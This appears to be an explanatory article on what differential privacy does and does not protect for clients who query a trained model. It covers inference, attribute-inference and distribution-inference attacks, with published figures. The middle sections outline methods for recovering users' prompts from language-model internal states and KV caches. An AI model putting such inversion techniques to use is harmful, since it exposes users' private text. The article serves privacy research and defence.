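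Some official wording is easier to misread. A NIST news item about the draft quotes Naomi Lefkovitz, one of the draft's editors, as saying that DP offers "robust privacy protection against attacks after the model is trained". The passage is about attacks that reconstruct training data, so "after" refers to when the attack happens, and the people at risk are those in the training set. A new client, who also arrives after training, could wrongly take the quote to cover them.

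Near and Darais explain DP by comparing a person's ordinary life with one in which they live off the grid and nobody knows they exist. Under DP, any outcome of the analysis should be about equally likely in both. But the probability that the provider holds a patient's test results is 1 if the patient submits a query and 0 if they live off the grid.

The hospitals' patients and the new client also have to trust different parties. In Near and Darais's terms, the hospitals are a trusted curator, and their patients don't need to trust the company that runs the classifier. The new client, who sends a raw record to that company, has to trust it completely.

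### "Post-processing covers everything that comes later"

The rule holds only for calculations that do not use the protected data again. Prediction meets this condition for the hospitals' patients but not for the new client, because the client's protected data, *x*, are its input. The provider has the raw record before any calculation begins.

The rule can protect a client who adds noise to their record before sending it. Tian and Tandon prove a version for queries: if a randomised procedure protects *x*, any further calculation on its output keeps the protection, provided the calculation has no other access to *x*. With enough noise, the guarantee also covers the answer, the provider's log and any model that the provider later trains on that log, but nobody adds this noise in an ordinary service.

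Privacy losses also add up differently for queries. Suppose ten DP analyses each use a separate tenth of a data set, with ε = 1 each. Under add/remove adjacency, the total privacy loss is still 1, because one person's record affects only one of the analyses. Tian and Tandon point out that the same does not hold for a query. If ten procedures each process one field of a client's record with ε = 1, the total is 10, because another record *x′* can differ in all ten fields at once.

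### "Federated learning keeps the data on the device"

Federated learning keeps records with their holders during training, but it doesn't determine where the finished model runs. Hospitals can train a classifier by federated learning and then install it on a company's server, in which case every new client's record must be sent to that server. A company can also train a model on records it holds centrally and then ship it to phones, where it can answer queries without sending them anywhere.

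Gboard combines federated training with a model that runs on the phone, so the two are easy to confuse. A new user's words can stay on the phone only because the model runs there.

Taking part in training does not protect a hospital's later records either. A client-level guarantee covers only the data the hospital held during training. When the hospital later sends a new patient's record to the shared server for a diagnosis, it discloses that record in full.

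### "A model that generalises treats old and new records alike"

There is some truth in this. A DP model cannot do much better on its training records than on new ones from the same population. To see why, suppose the training records and a new record *z* are all independent draws from that population. Replacing one training record with *z* produces a data set of exactly the same kind, and exchange adjacency limits the effect of the replacement. The expected error rates therefore satisfy

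$$\text{error on new records}\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\text{error on training records}+\delta ,$$

where ε and δ are the values for exchange adjacency. At ε = 0.1, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of its training records is wrong on at most about 11.1% of new ones, ignoring δ.

Differentially private training makes a classifier treat old and new records similarly, which is good for accuracy on new records but doesn't stop its answers from revealing information about a new client. Suppose the classifier gives one patient's record a 92% probability of heart disease, and would have given it 91% if that patient had never been in the training set. It gives a second patient's record 4%. The training guarantee limits the difference between 92% and 91%. Someone trying to tell from the answer which of the two patients sent a query relies on the difference between 92% and 4%, and the classifier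 would be useless for diagnosis without that difference. The answer therefore reveals about as much about a new client as it would about a training-set patient who submitted the same record.

### "The provider receives only an embedding"

A language model splits a text into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The results after each layer are the model's *internal states*. In *collaborative inference*, the client's device runs the first few layers and sends only the internal states, not the text, to a server that runs the rest.

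This does not provide a query guarantee. Without added noise, the encoding is a fixed function *h*, and the provider sees *h*(*x*). If *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x′*) differ, the output *h*(*x*) has probability 1 for *x* and 0 for *x′*, as with the genome. Any protection has to come from the difficulty of recovering *x* from *h*(*x*).

Researchers have long doubted this protection. *Privacy in Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey by Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, describes an attack by He and colleagues on a neural network split among several parties, in which one malicious party could recover any input. The survey also found that most defences protected published data sets or training, and only a handful protected queries. Large language models seemed safer, because they have many more layers and the deeper ones hold more abstract information.

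Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this assumption. They considered a server that follows the rules but tries to read what it receives, and an outside auditor who inspects internal states for safety reasons. In their main attacks, the attacker has the model's weights and works in two stages:

1. Start with made-up embeddings, run them through the model and adjust them until the resulting internal states match the observed ones.
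2. For each position, pick the token whose true embedding is closest to the result.

This search becomes unstable in deep layers, so Dong and colleagues built the made-up embeddings from a fixed set of basis vectors. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, this leaves about 4,000 numbers to find per token, compared with more than 120,000 in an older method that gave every token in the vocabulary its own variable.

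The attacks targeted 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens each, on a 32-layer version of Llama-2. The token F1 score in this table measures the overlap between the original and recovered tokens, with 100 for a perfect match.

| Layer whose states the attacker sees | Prompts recovered exactly | Token score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | 27.4% | 75.3 |
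| 32 (last) | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Running more layers on the phone makes prompts harder to recover, but the protection grows slowly. If a phone can run only two layers before handing over the computation, an attacker could recover more than half of these prompts word for word. The token score is lower at layer 16 than at layer 24, probably because of the attack and not the model, since Dong and colleagues report that the search stalled earlier at layer 16.

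Longer texts were also vulnerable. From the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, the attack recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token score of 86.9. Dong and colleagues call this nearly perfect, which overstates the result because roughly one token in eight was wrong, but a medical history with that many errors still reveals the patient's condition. On the 25 longest prompts from each of two sets of health questions, the best settings scored 97.9 and 96.7, although every recovered prompt contained at least one error. Many errors replaced a word with a closely related one, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

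The attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. When the target was a medical model fine-tuned from Llama-3 and the attacker had to imitate it with the original Llama-3, the best score on mental health questions was 43. An attacker without the weights did better by training a separate model to translate internal states back into text, which scored 81.6 on inputs of about 1,000 tokens. To train this model, the attacker must collect internal states for texts similar to the victim's, and the model failed on programming questions when its training texts were on general topics. Dong and colleagues also tested four defences, including DP noise, and none stopped this second kind of attack without badly damaging the target model's output. Other work studies adding noise to embeddings, with weaker guarantees than local DP.

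*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how providers run language models, takes the 4,112-token result as evidence that depth does not reliably protect privacy.

### Text recovered from a model's cache

An attacker can also recover the prompt from a second set of numbers, the language model's *KV cache*. As the model processes text, it computes two vectors for each token in every layer, a key and a value, and stores them in this cache so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token of the answer.

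An ordinary provider already has the prompt, so it has no need to attack the cache. The cache matters in services that try to hide the prompt from the provider by processing it inside protected hardware. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, explain that the cache often fills many gigabytes, so fast services deliberately keep it unencrypted outside the protected area. They assume an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights but cannot see inside the hardware.

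Their most effective attack guesses the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs a copy of the model on a candidate token, compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one, and accepts the token if the match is far closer than for other candidates. The attacker can work token by token because a cache entry depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 500-token prompt takes at most 64 million trials, whereas guessing the entire prompt at once could take 128,000⁵⁰⁰. In practice, the token-by-token attack takes far fewer trials than this maximum because the attacker tries the most plausible next tokens first. On a small Llama model, limiting the search to the most likely eighth of the vocabulary cut the average time per layer from 5.1 to 2.2 seconds and kept 96% of the accuracy.

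Luo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. In the version shown here, the attacker first feeds known texts to the model to learn how close a true match should be, which a provider can easily do. The scores measure similarity in meaning, and 1 is a perfect match.

| The attacker's copy of the model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights as the target (five models) | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 1.00 |
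| The public model from which the target was fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| An earlier Llama model with different weights | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The cache of any single layer is enough for this attack. The middle-layer score does not support Luo and colleagues' claim that the attack is highly effective against fine-tuned models. Small errors also accumulate, because one wrong token spoils the comparison for those that follow. On one passage, the attack on the last layer of the fine-tuned model had a 97.8% chance of getting each token right. If errors are independent, the attacker has about an 11% chance of recovering 100 tokens in a row.

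A cruder attack feeds the stolen cache back into the model with the instruction "Repeat the previous content". Its average score was 0.58, which was often enough to reveal what a conversation was about. Luo and colleagues propose using secret matrices to scramble the cache in a way the model can undo. In their tests, this reduced the output of all three of their attacks to noise and mostly added less than 1% to the response time. Like encryption, it protects the client from someone who has the cache but not the secret matrices, but it does not provide a DP guarantee.

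Neither team attacked a model trained with DP, but there is little reason to expect such a model to resist. The attacker computes with the finished weights, and the attacker's copy contains the same training noise as the provider's.

### When the provider logs queries and trains on them

Training and inference are no longer separate if the provider keeps the queries and uses them to train the next model. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hiding prompts from language model providers, cites research showing that providers may store prompts persistently and that models may memorise them. Mireshghallah and colleagues complained in 2020 that some services did not explain what happened to users' data after processing, or even mention that the data went to the cloud.

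Suppose the provider logs the new patient's record in January. In June it adds the logged queries to the hospitals' data, trains a new classifier with ε = 1 and releases it. The patient's record is now training data, so a new training guarantee applies to it. Other users see only the June classifier's answers, and they can learn little more about the patient than if the provider had left the record out. Without DP, the new classifier might have memorised the record and exposed it to them.

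By June, the provider's view includes both the record *x* and the new weights θ₂. Let *S* be the set of views that contain *x*. As before, the provider's view falls in *S* with probability 1 if *x* was submitted and 0 if it was not. Composition would add the June privacy loss of 1 to a January loss that is not finite, so the total is not finite either.

The log is also outside the guarantee. If an intruder copies it in September, the June classifier still satisfies DP, but the intruder has no reason to study it. Near and Darais similarly write that a leak of the raw training records will "completely nullify" any DP guarantee for that data set.

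The strength of the June guarantee depends on the privacy unit and the number of training runs. If the unit is a single query and the patient sent 20 queries, group privacy allows a total privacy loss of 20 at ε = 1 and δ = 0. Privacy loss also adds up across training runs. A provider that retrains every month on a log containing the patient's record, with ε = 1 each time, could reach a total of 12 within a year. The same applies to the hospitals' patients if each new run reuses their records.

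Near and Darais note that an organisation that publishes its DP results once can delete the original data afterwards. A provider could likewise delete its log after the June training, but this would not undo anything it had done with the record between January and June.

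## What a privately trained model reveals about people who were never in its data

A new client can lose privacy without sending a query. Suppose an insurer knows an applicant's age and a few of their symptoms. The insurer can enter these into the hospitals' classifier and get a probability of heart disease. The classifier works even though none of the hospitals has treated the applicant, because the applicant resembles the patients in its training set.

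In *attribute inference*, an attacker who knows some of a person's attributes, *v*, guesses another, *t*, by picking the value with the highest probability Pr[*t* | *v*]. Statisticians fill gaps in survey data the same way and call it *imputation*. The attacker needs a source for these probabilities, such as a collection of similar records or a released model.

### An attack built from noisy counts

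Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, tested how well this works when the source satisfies DP. He took 30,718 records from a survey of adults and assumed that the data holder releases only counts: how many people work in each occupation and, within each occupation, how many are women, how many have a degree, and so on. The data holder adds noise to every count. For a person with known attributes *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, the attacker gives each possible occupation *s* the score

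$$\Pr[s]\prod_{i=1}^{m}\Pr[v_i\mid s]$$

and picks the occupation with the highest score.

Each person adds one to *m* of the counts, so the noise on each count must grow in proportion to *m*/ε. With five known attributes and ε = 1, its standard deviation is about seven people. Noise of this size hides any one person but barely changes a count in the thousands, and the attack depends only on the proportions between the counts.

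Always guessing the most common of the 14 occupations would be right 13% of the time, and always guessing the most common marital status would be right 45% of the time. Cormode's attack did better on both, and its accuracy fell only gradually as he lowered ε. For about a quarter of the people, it assigned more than 80% probability to one marital status. In the best cases, these predictions were right 85% of the time. The attack was about as accurate for people whose records Cormode had left out of the counts.

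### When the client's answer leaks

An attacker can do more if they also know the answer *y* that belongs to a client's record, for example because they have seen the client's diagnosis. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr[t\mid v,y]\;\propto\;\Pr[t\mid v]\cdot\Pr[y\mid v,t].$$

The first factor is imputation. The attacker can get the second from the classifier by submitting the record once with each possible value of *t* and noting the probability it assigns to *y*. Suppose that 10% of people like the client carry a certain gene variant, and that the classifier gives heart disease a probability of 60% for carriers and 20% for everyone else. If the attacker learns that the client has heart disease, the probability that the client is a carrier rises from 10% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18) = 25%.

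The client is worse off if the classifier's own output leaks. The trained classifier always returns the same probabilities for the same record, so an attacker who knows all but one of the client's attributes can try each possible value of the missing one and see which reproduces the leaked probabilities.

### The Texas and census experiments

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), Jayaraman and Evans measured how much a neural network helps an attacker beyond what imputation achieves without it. They built two data sets. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 hospitals, and the network predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has 1,676,013 records from the 2019 US census data, and the network predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. They trained a small network on 50,000 randomly chosen records from each data set.

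The attacker has 10,000 records with one attribute missing and wants to identify 100 people who have a particular value of that attribute. For Texas-100X the value was Hispanic ethnicity, which 28% of the patients had, and for Census19 it was Asian race, which 6% of the people had. Jayaraman and Evans chose these as stand-ins for sensitive attributes in general. They scored each attack by its *precision*, the share of the 100 people identified who had the value.

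Their new attack is *white-box*, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can watch its individual neurons. It works as follows for Texas-100X:

1. The attacker collects some complete records of other people and sets the ethnicity to "Hispanic" in all of them, whether or not this is true.
2. They run these records through the network and find the ten neurons that react most strongly when the entry is true and less when it is false.
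3. They write "Hispanic" into each target's record, run it through the network and take a weighted average of those ten neurons' activity.
4. They list the 100 targets with the highest averages.

For comparison, Jayaraman and Evans trained a network to impute the missing attribute from the attacker's own records, without using the target model. They also repeated the white-box attack on models trained with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

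| Data set | Attacker's own records | Imputation without the model | White-box attack, no DP | White-box attack, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X | 5,000 | 62% | 49% | 49% |
| Texas-100X | 500 | 39% | 52% | 48% |
| Texas-100X | 50 | 24% | 47% | 46% |
| Census19 | 5,000 | 91% | 85% | 88% |
| Census19 | 500 | 25% | 82% | 85% |
| Census19 | 50 | 55% | 67% | 76% |

DP training made almost no difference to the attack on Texas-100X, although it reduced the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. On Census19, the model's accuracy stayed at 86% and the attack became slightly more precise. Jayaraman and Evans think the attack became more precise because the training noise happened to strengthen the correlation between some neurons and race. The average correlation for the ten chosen neurons rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

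They then compared people in the training set with people outside it, using the DP models and an attacker with 5,000 records.

| Attack | Texas-100X, in training set | Texas-100X, unseen | Census19, in training set | Census19, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 63% | 91% | 88% |
| White-box | 49% | 48% | 88% | 89% |
| White-box score multiplied by imputation score | 62% | 55% | 89% | 91% |
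| White-box and imputation combined by a decision tree | 62% | 59% | 90% | 86% |

The white-box attack exposed people outside the training set as much as those in it. The largest gap was seven points, for one combined attack on Texas-100X. The figures are averages of five runs with margins of up to six points, so that gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

Jayaraman and Evans also tested whether removing patients' records from the training data would protect them. Using models trained without DP, they looked for Texas patients whom imputation would have confidently labeled non-Hispanic but the white-box attack flagged as Hispanic. Each run had about 76 such patients, about 39 of whom were Hispanic. The researchers removed those 39 patients' records from the training set and retrained the model. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, so refusing to contribute their records would not have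 helped most of these patients. Another 11 Hispanic patients had become exposed.

Jayaraman and Evans write that the attack can "reliably identify" some people whom imputation misses, but in this group of Texas patients it was right only about half the time. The attack also needs the model's weights. In their tests, the best earlier attacks that only query the model did no better on their own than picking people at random, and adding them to imputation rarely improved on imputation alone. This is some reassurance for clients whose provider keeps its weights secret, but only about attributes that the model takes as inputs. If the model's output is itself the sensitive fact, such as the probability of heart disease, an insurer can learn it with an ordinary query.

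### What a small gap measures

A precision of 88% for people in the training set and 89% for everyone else shows both that DP worked and that everyone is exposed.

In earlier theoretical work, Yeom and colleagues measured attribute inference by an attacker's *advantage*, the difference between their accuracy on training records and on other records. DP limits this difference for the same reason that it limits membership inference, but it doesn't limit the two accuracies themselves. The advantage would be zero whether a model let an attacker correctly infer the attribute for 6% of each group or for 88%.

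A new client cares about a different comparison, between what an attacker can infer with the model and without it. On Texas-100X at ε = 1, the white-box advantage, as Yeom and colleagues define it, was 0.01. However, access to the model raised precision from 0.24 to 0.46 for an attacker with 50 records of their own.

The gain disappears when the attacker has 5,000 records, which are enough to learn how ethnicity relates to the other attributes. A network trained directly to infer ethnicity can do better than the target model, which learned about ethnicity only as a by-product of learning to predict surgical procedures. Releasing the model then adds little risk, but the client is no safer, because the attacker can infer ethnicity without it.

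The gains for attackers with few records are probably overstated. On Census19, imputation was much worse with 500 records than with 50, and on Texas-100X with 50 records it was worse than chance. A real attacker with so little data could use published statistics or common sense instead of a badly trained network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DP does not remove the risk, but weaker evidence of how much risk the model adds.

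### The warfarin study

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) studies a case in which a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has leaked. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke, and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers have built models that predict it from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details.

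Fredrikson and his co-authors trained such a model, a linear regression, on 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. Their attacker wants to learn a patient's genes and has the model, the patient's actual stable dose and some background information, such as age and race. The attacker also knows how common each attribute is and how large the model's errors usually are, which published studies often report.

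The attack, which they call *model inversion*, runs the model forwards on every record the patient could have. VKORC1 comes in three combinations, G/G, A/G and A/A. For each combination *t*, the attacker computes

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_{x}\;\pi\big(y,f(x)\big)\prod_i p_i(x_i),$$

where the sum covers every record *x* that contains *t* and matches what the attacker knows. The factor π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is large when the model's predicted dose *f*(*x*) is close to the patient's real dose *y*, and the product is larger for records made up of common attributes. The attacker chooses the combination with the highest score.

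The attack guessed the VKORC1 combination correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model trained directly to predict the gene did only about five points better than the attack. The attack failed for CYP2C9, where it was no more accurate than always guessing the most common variant, which is right 75% of the time. The direct model failed there too, which suggests that these data contain too little information about CYP2C9 for a linear model to predict it.

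The 58% figure is for patients in the training set. The attack on VKORC1 was about three points less accurate for patients outside it. So roughly 19 of the 22 points the attacker gains over guessing also apply to people who never contributed a record, and DP is designed to remove the other three.

At ε ≤ 1, Fredrikson and colleagues found no difference in the attack's accuracy between patients in the training data and outsiders. But unlike in the Texas and census experiments, DP also protected the outsiders. At ε = 1, the attack on VKORC1 beat guessing by only about five points, probably because the noise had damaged the relationship between gene and dose that doctors need the model for. In a simulated 90-day clinical trial, patients who started on doses from DP models with ε ≤ 5 had up to 1.26 times the risk of death or other serious harm as patients given the usual fixed starting dose.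 Above ε = 5, the models were useful again to both doctors and the attacker.

The same ε can also protect outsiders to different degrees, so a patient can't tell from ε alone how much a release will help someone infer their genes. Besides the regression, Fredrikson and colleagues tested a DP method that publishes an artificial version of the whole data set. At every ε they tried, the artificial data revealed more about VKORC1 than the regression did.

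The harm to patients in this study reflects the DP methods of 2014. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* applied a newer method to the warfarin data in 2023, improving on the one Fredrikson and colleagues used for regression. A better method would harm patients less, but it would probably also preserve more of the relationship between gene and dose, which makes the attack on people outside the training data possible. Researchers still build dosing models that use a patient's genes, as in *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (October 2026).

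### Inferring the make-up of the training set

Attackers can also target a group instead of a person. In a *distribution inference* attack, they use the model to infer a statistical property of its training data, such as the proportion of women. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that trains a classifier for the risk of sepsis. An insurer could compare the classifier's accuracy across ages and races to determine whether the training patients came mainly from intensive care or from the emergency department, and then use this against the hospital's patients.

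*Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines the attack as a game much like the coin-flip test for membership. The trainer flips a coin to choose between two populations, for example one with 50% women and one with 20%, and trains a model on a sample from the chosen one. The attacker sees the model and guesses which population the trainer used.

DP offers no useful limit here because the two training sets differ in far more than one record. Changing a training set of 50,000 records from 50% to 20% women means replacing 15,000 of them, so group privacy would multiply ε by at least 15,000.

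In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested an attack that needs only the model's answers. It distinguished between two possible proportions of women in the training data 89% of the time on Texas-100X and 90% on Census19, where guessing would give 50%. They estimated that the attacker learned only about as much as they would from seeing two people drawn at random from the training population. Defences based on noise, including DP training, did little to prevent this. Resampling the training records so that the model no longer reflects the original proportion worked well if the developer knew which property to hide.

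Naidu proposes a different defence, which trains the finished model further on data from the other population and penalises it for making different kinds of errors for different groups. On US income data, this reduced the accuracy gap that the attacker exploits from about 15% to under 4%. The paper's proof defines the attacker's success as a difference in how often the model predicts "yes", so it does not cover attackers who study the model in other ways. Neither defence is meant to stop an insurer from typing one applicant's symptoms into a classifier.

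### Whether population facts can violate privacy

Experts disagree about whether such inferences are a privacy problem. The dispute became public in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to protect its 2020 results with DP. A team led by Kenny used names, addresses and census statistics to predict the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. The predictions were as accurate with the DP statistics as with the 2010 data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

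Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* with the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. The medical researchers discovered this causal link before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. To say otherwise, Bun and colleagues argue, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the conclusion is about smokers in general, not Mr S. If he didn't smoke, the same finding would lead to a different conclusion about him, just as the predicted race of a voter can change when the voter moves house.

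Cormode had argued for the other view a decade earlier. He starts from the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 definition, under which a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets someone determine that person's value more accurately than they could without it. By this definition, the studies on smoking did disclose something about Mr S. Cormode says that an attacker who wants to know somebody's secret does not care whether that person took part in the study. The attacker could not have afforded to run a genetic study with thousands of participants, but can use the results for free once someone publishes them.

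No useful statistic can satisfy Dalenius's definition. Cormode repeats an example by Dwork, in which an attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A survey of heights in Lithuania then reveals her height, although she took no part in it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) also rejects before-and-after comparisons because they count anything learned from the data as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. Cormode argues that the Terry Gross example seems far-fetched only because it relies on such odd knowledge. A realistic attacker needs only to assume that a person resembles others of the same age, sex and background, and can learn the rest from DP statistics.

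He also concedes that population facts are often the whole purpose of collecting the data, so he doubts that any future method will resolve the problem. If a study finds that moderate wine drinking lowers the risk of heart disease, a reader may benefit from changing their habits, while a healthcare provider may use the same finding to decide whom to treat first. He grants, too, that the attacker gets only probabilities. A blackmailer may not mind a few false accusations, but a court should demand much more certainty before it grants a search warrant. Wrong guesses also do harm, because an insurer can refuse someone over an illness they do not have.

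Dalenius's criterion compares the world with a release to the world without one, whereas DP compares two releases that differ in one person's record. A new client contributed no record, so the two releases are identical and the privacy loss is exactly zero, which is true but useless to the client. Han and Wang write in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees* that DP assumes, rather than proves, that learning about one person from other people's records is not a violation.

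*Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (Ji, Lipton and Elkan, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of privacy: revealing a family's susceptibility to a genetic condition might violate *population privacy*, while revealing that a particular patient has the condition would violate *individual privacy*. The paper uses "privacy" only for the individual kind, partly because people can hardly protect themselves against inferences from other people's data. That is a sensible limit for a survey of DP methods, but new clients who can't protect themselves against such inferences have reason to want protection from someone else.

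Bun and colleagues are right that the North Carolina predictions reveal no failure of DP. The predictions were equally accurate with the older data, so the DP release does not seem to have given attackers anything new. The case of Mr S is also easy, because it is already well known that smoking causes cancer. Jayaraman and Evans accept the argument from science where the attacker could learn the same correlations from public data, but not where the model is the only source. If the hospitals' classifier has learned an unpublished link between routine blood tests and a stigmatised disease, releasing the classifier exposes people who were previously safe, even though it violates no one's DP guarantee.

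Keeping a person's records out of the training set does not prevent the model from revealing information about them. Jayaraman and Evans see only two remedies, restricting access to the model or limiting what it discloses about the population. Fredrikson and colleagues likewise suggest that strict access control may be the best answer where a model cannot be both useful and private. The hospitals and the provider make these decisions without the new client.

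## Local differential privacy on the submitted record, and its cost in accuracy

New clients can randomise their own record before sending it, a protection that does not depend on the hospitals or the provider. If the randomisation satisfies local DP, the client has the query guarantee that DP training lacks, and nothing the provider does with the noisy record can weaken it. The client only has to trust the software that adds the noise.

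Local differential privacy reduces accuracy because the noise that stops the provider from telling which record the client holds also makes it harder to work out the right answer for that record.

### How a client can randomise a record

If a record can take *K* values, the client can use *K*-way randomised response, which extends Warner's coin flips to more than two values. The client sends the true value with probability e^ε/(e^ε + *K* − 1) and each of the other values with probability 1/(e^ε + *K* − 1). The ratio of these probabilities is e^ε, so the method satisfies local DP. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) proves that, by one measure of usefulness, no local DP method does better once ε is large enough. With ten possible values and ε = 1, the client sends the true value 23% of the time.

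Laplace noise is the usual choice for numbers. The probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, and the average error equals the range of possible values divided by ε. For an age between 0 and 100, the average error is 100 years at ε = 1 and 10 years at ε = 10. If a total ε of 10 is split evenly across a record with ten such fields, each field gets ε = 1, and the average error in the age is again 100 years.

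### The highest accuracy any classifier can reach

Suppose there are *K* equally likely conditions and the client's record determines which one they have. The client sends a randomised message, and the provider's classifier names a condition. Let *Sₖ* be the set of messages for which it names condition *k*, and let *Qⱼ*(*Sₖ*) be the probability that a client with condition *j* sends a message in that set. The classifier's accuracy is

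$$A=\frac1K\sum_k Q_k(S_k).$$

Local DP holds for every pair of records, and so for every pair of conditions. It gives *Qⱼ*(*Sₖ*) ≥ e^(−ε) *Qₖ*(*Sₖ*), which means that a set of messages common among clients with condition *k* cannot be very rare among the others. Adding this up over all *j* gives

$$\sum_j Q_j(S_k)\;\ge\;\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\varepsilon}\big)\,Q_k(S_k).$$

Now add up over all *k*. Every message gets exactly one label, so for each *j* the probabilities *Qⱼ*(*Sₖ*) sum to 1, and the left side comes to *K*. The right side comes to (1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−ε)) *KA*. Therefore

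$$A\;\le\;\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

| ε | 2 conditions | 10 conditions | 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 96.8% |

The column for two conditions matches the limit on membership inference, because membership inference is also a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A larger model or a better method of removing noise cannot exceed the ceiling, because both only post-process the message. The ceiling also holds when the record leaves some doubt about the condition.

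Real conditions are not equally common. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, prove a version for that case. If a guess has probability *p* of being right before anyone sees the message, then afterwards it has a probability of at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p}.$$

Setting *p* = 1/*K* gives the ceiling above. For a disease that affects 1% of clients, the limit is 2.7% at ε = 1, so a client who receives a positive result is almost certainly healthy. At ε = 4, the limit is 36%. When one answer is very common, the limit is high but means little. If 80% of clients are healthy, it allows 92% accuracy at ε = 1, but a classifier that ignores the message and always answers "healthy" already gets 80%.

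Swanberg and colleagues derived their formula to bound an attacker's success, but it also bounds a classifier's accuracy. An attacker who wants to learn the client's diagnosis and a provider who wants to supply it face the same task. If the provider works out the diagnosis from the message alone, the client cannot both receive a reliable diagnosis and hide it from the provider.

Randomised response applied to the condition itself reaches the accuracy ceiling exactly, but a client can only apply it if they already know their condition, and then they do not need the provider.

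### Why a crowd does not help

Local DP works in surveys because the errors in many respondents' answers cancel out. In *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016), the formula for the variance of a survey estimate has the number of respondents in its denominator, so a large enough survey can be precise at any ε above zero.

In *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy*, Mansbridge and colleagues (2020) use local differential privacy to measure a classifier's accuracy without seeing anyone's record. Each volunteer runs the classifier on their own record and reports whether it was right, flipping the report with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, 27% of the reports are flipped. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about one percentage point with 10,000 volunteers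 and about 100 points with one.

A prediction about one patient is like a survey with one respondent. Records from more patients would let the provider estimate how common heart disease is, but not determine whether this patient has it.

Survey designers can also strengthen local DP by *shuffling*, in which a trusted intermediary mixes the noisy reports so that nobody can tell who sent which. Liu and colleagues point out that a question to a language model normally comes from a single user, so there are no other people's reports to mix it with.

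### Adding noise to a short summary of the record

A small colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. If a client splits a privacy budget of ε = 10 evenly among these numbers, the average error in each number is about 307 times the range of a pixel. Mansbridge and colleagues avoid this by compressing the picture first.

1. The provider trains an *encoder*, a neural network that turns a picture into 32 numbers. For CIFAR-10, training rewards the encoder for giving similar numbers to two altered versions of the same picture and different numbers to different pictures. At some settings, the provider also adds noise during this training so that the numbers remain useful when a client adds noise later.
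2. The encoder's last step limits its output. If the absolute values of the 32 numbers add up to more than a limit *l*, it scales them down until they add up to *l*. The outputs for any two pictures then differ by at most 2*l* in total.
3. The client downloads the encoder, runs it on their own device, and adds Laplace noise with an average size of 2*l*/ε to each number.
4. The client sends only the noisy numbers.

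The probability density of this noise falls by a factor of e for every 2*l*/ε of distance. Any two encoded pictures are at most 2*l* apart, so the probability densities of any message under the two differ by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound holds whatever the encoder has learned, though a bad encoder makes the answers worse.

The provider also needs labelled examples to train a classifier. In the experiments, the people who supply these examples send noisy numbers and a label randomised by *K*-way randomised response. They allocate 70% of their ε to the picture and 30% to the label, so a training ε of 10 is split into 7 and 3. Training accounts for the known probabilities of false labels.

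Mansbridge and colleagues then tested the classifier on clean new pictures and, separately, on pictures to which new clients had added noise at the same ε used for the pictures in the training examples.

| Training ε | Accuracy on clean queries | Query ε | Accuracy on noisy queries | Approximate ceiling for Laplace noise | Ceiling for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9% | 7.0 | 45.0% | 80.7% | 99.2% |
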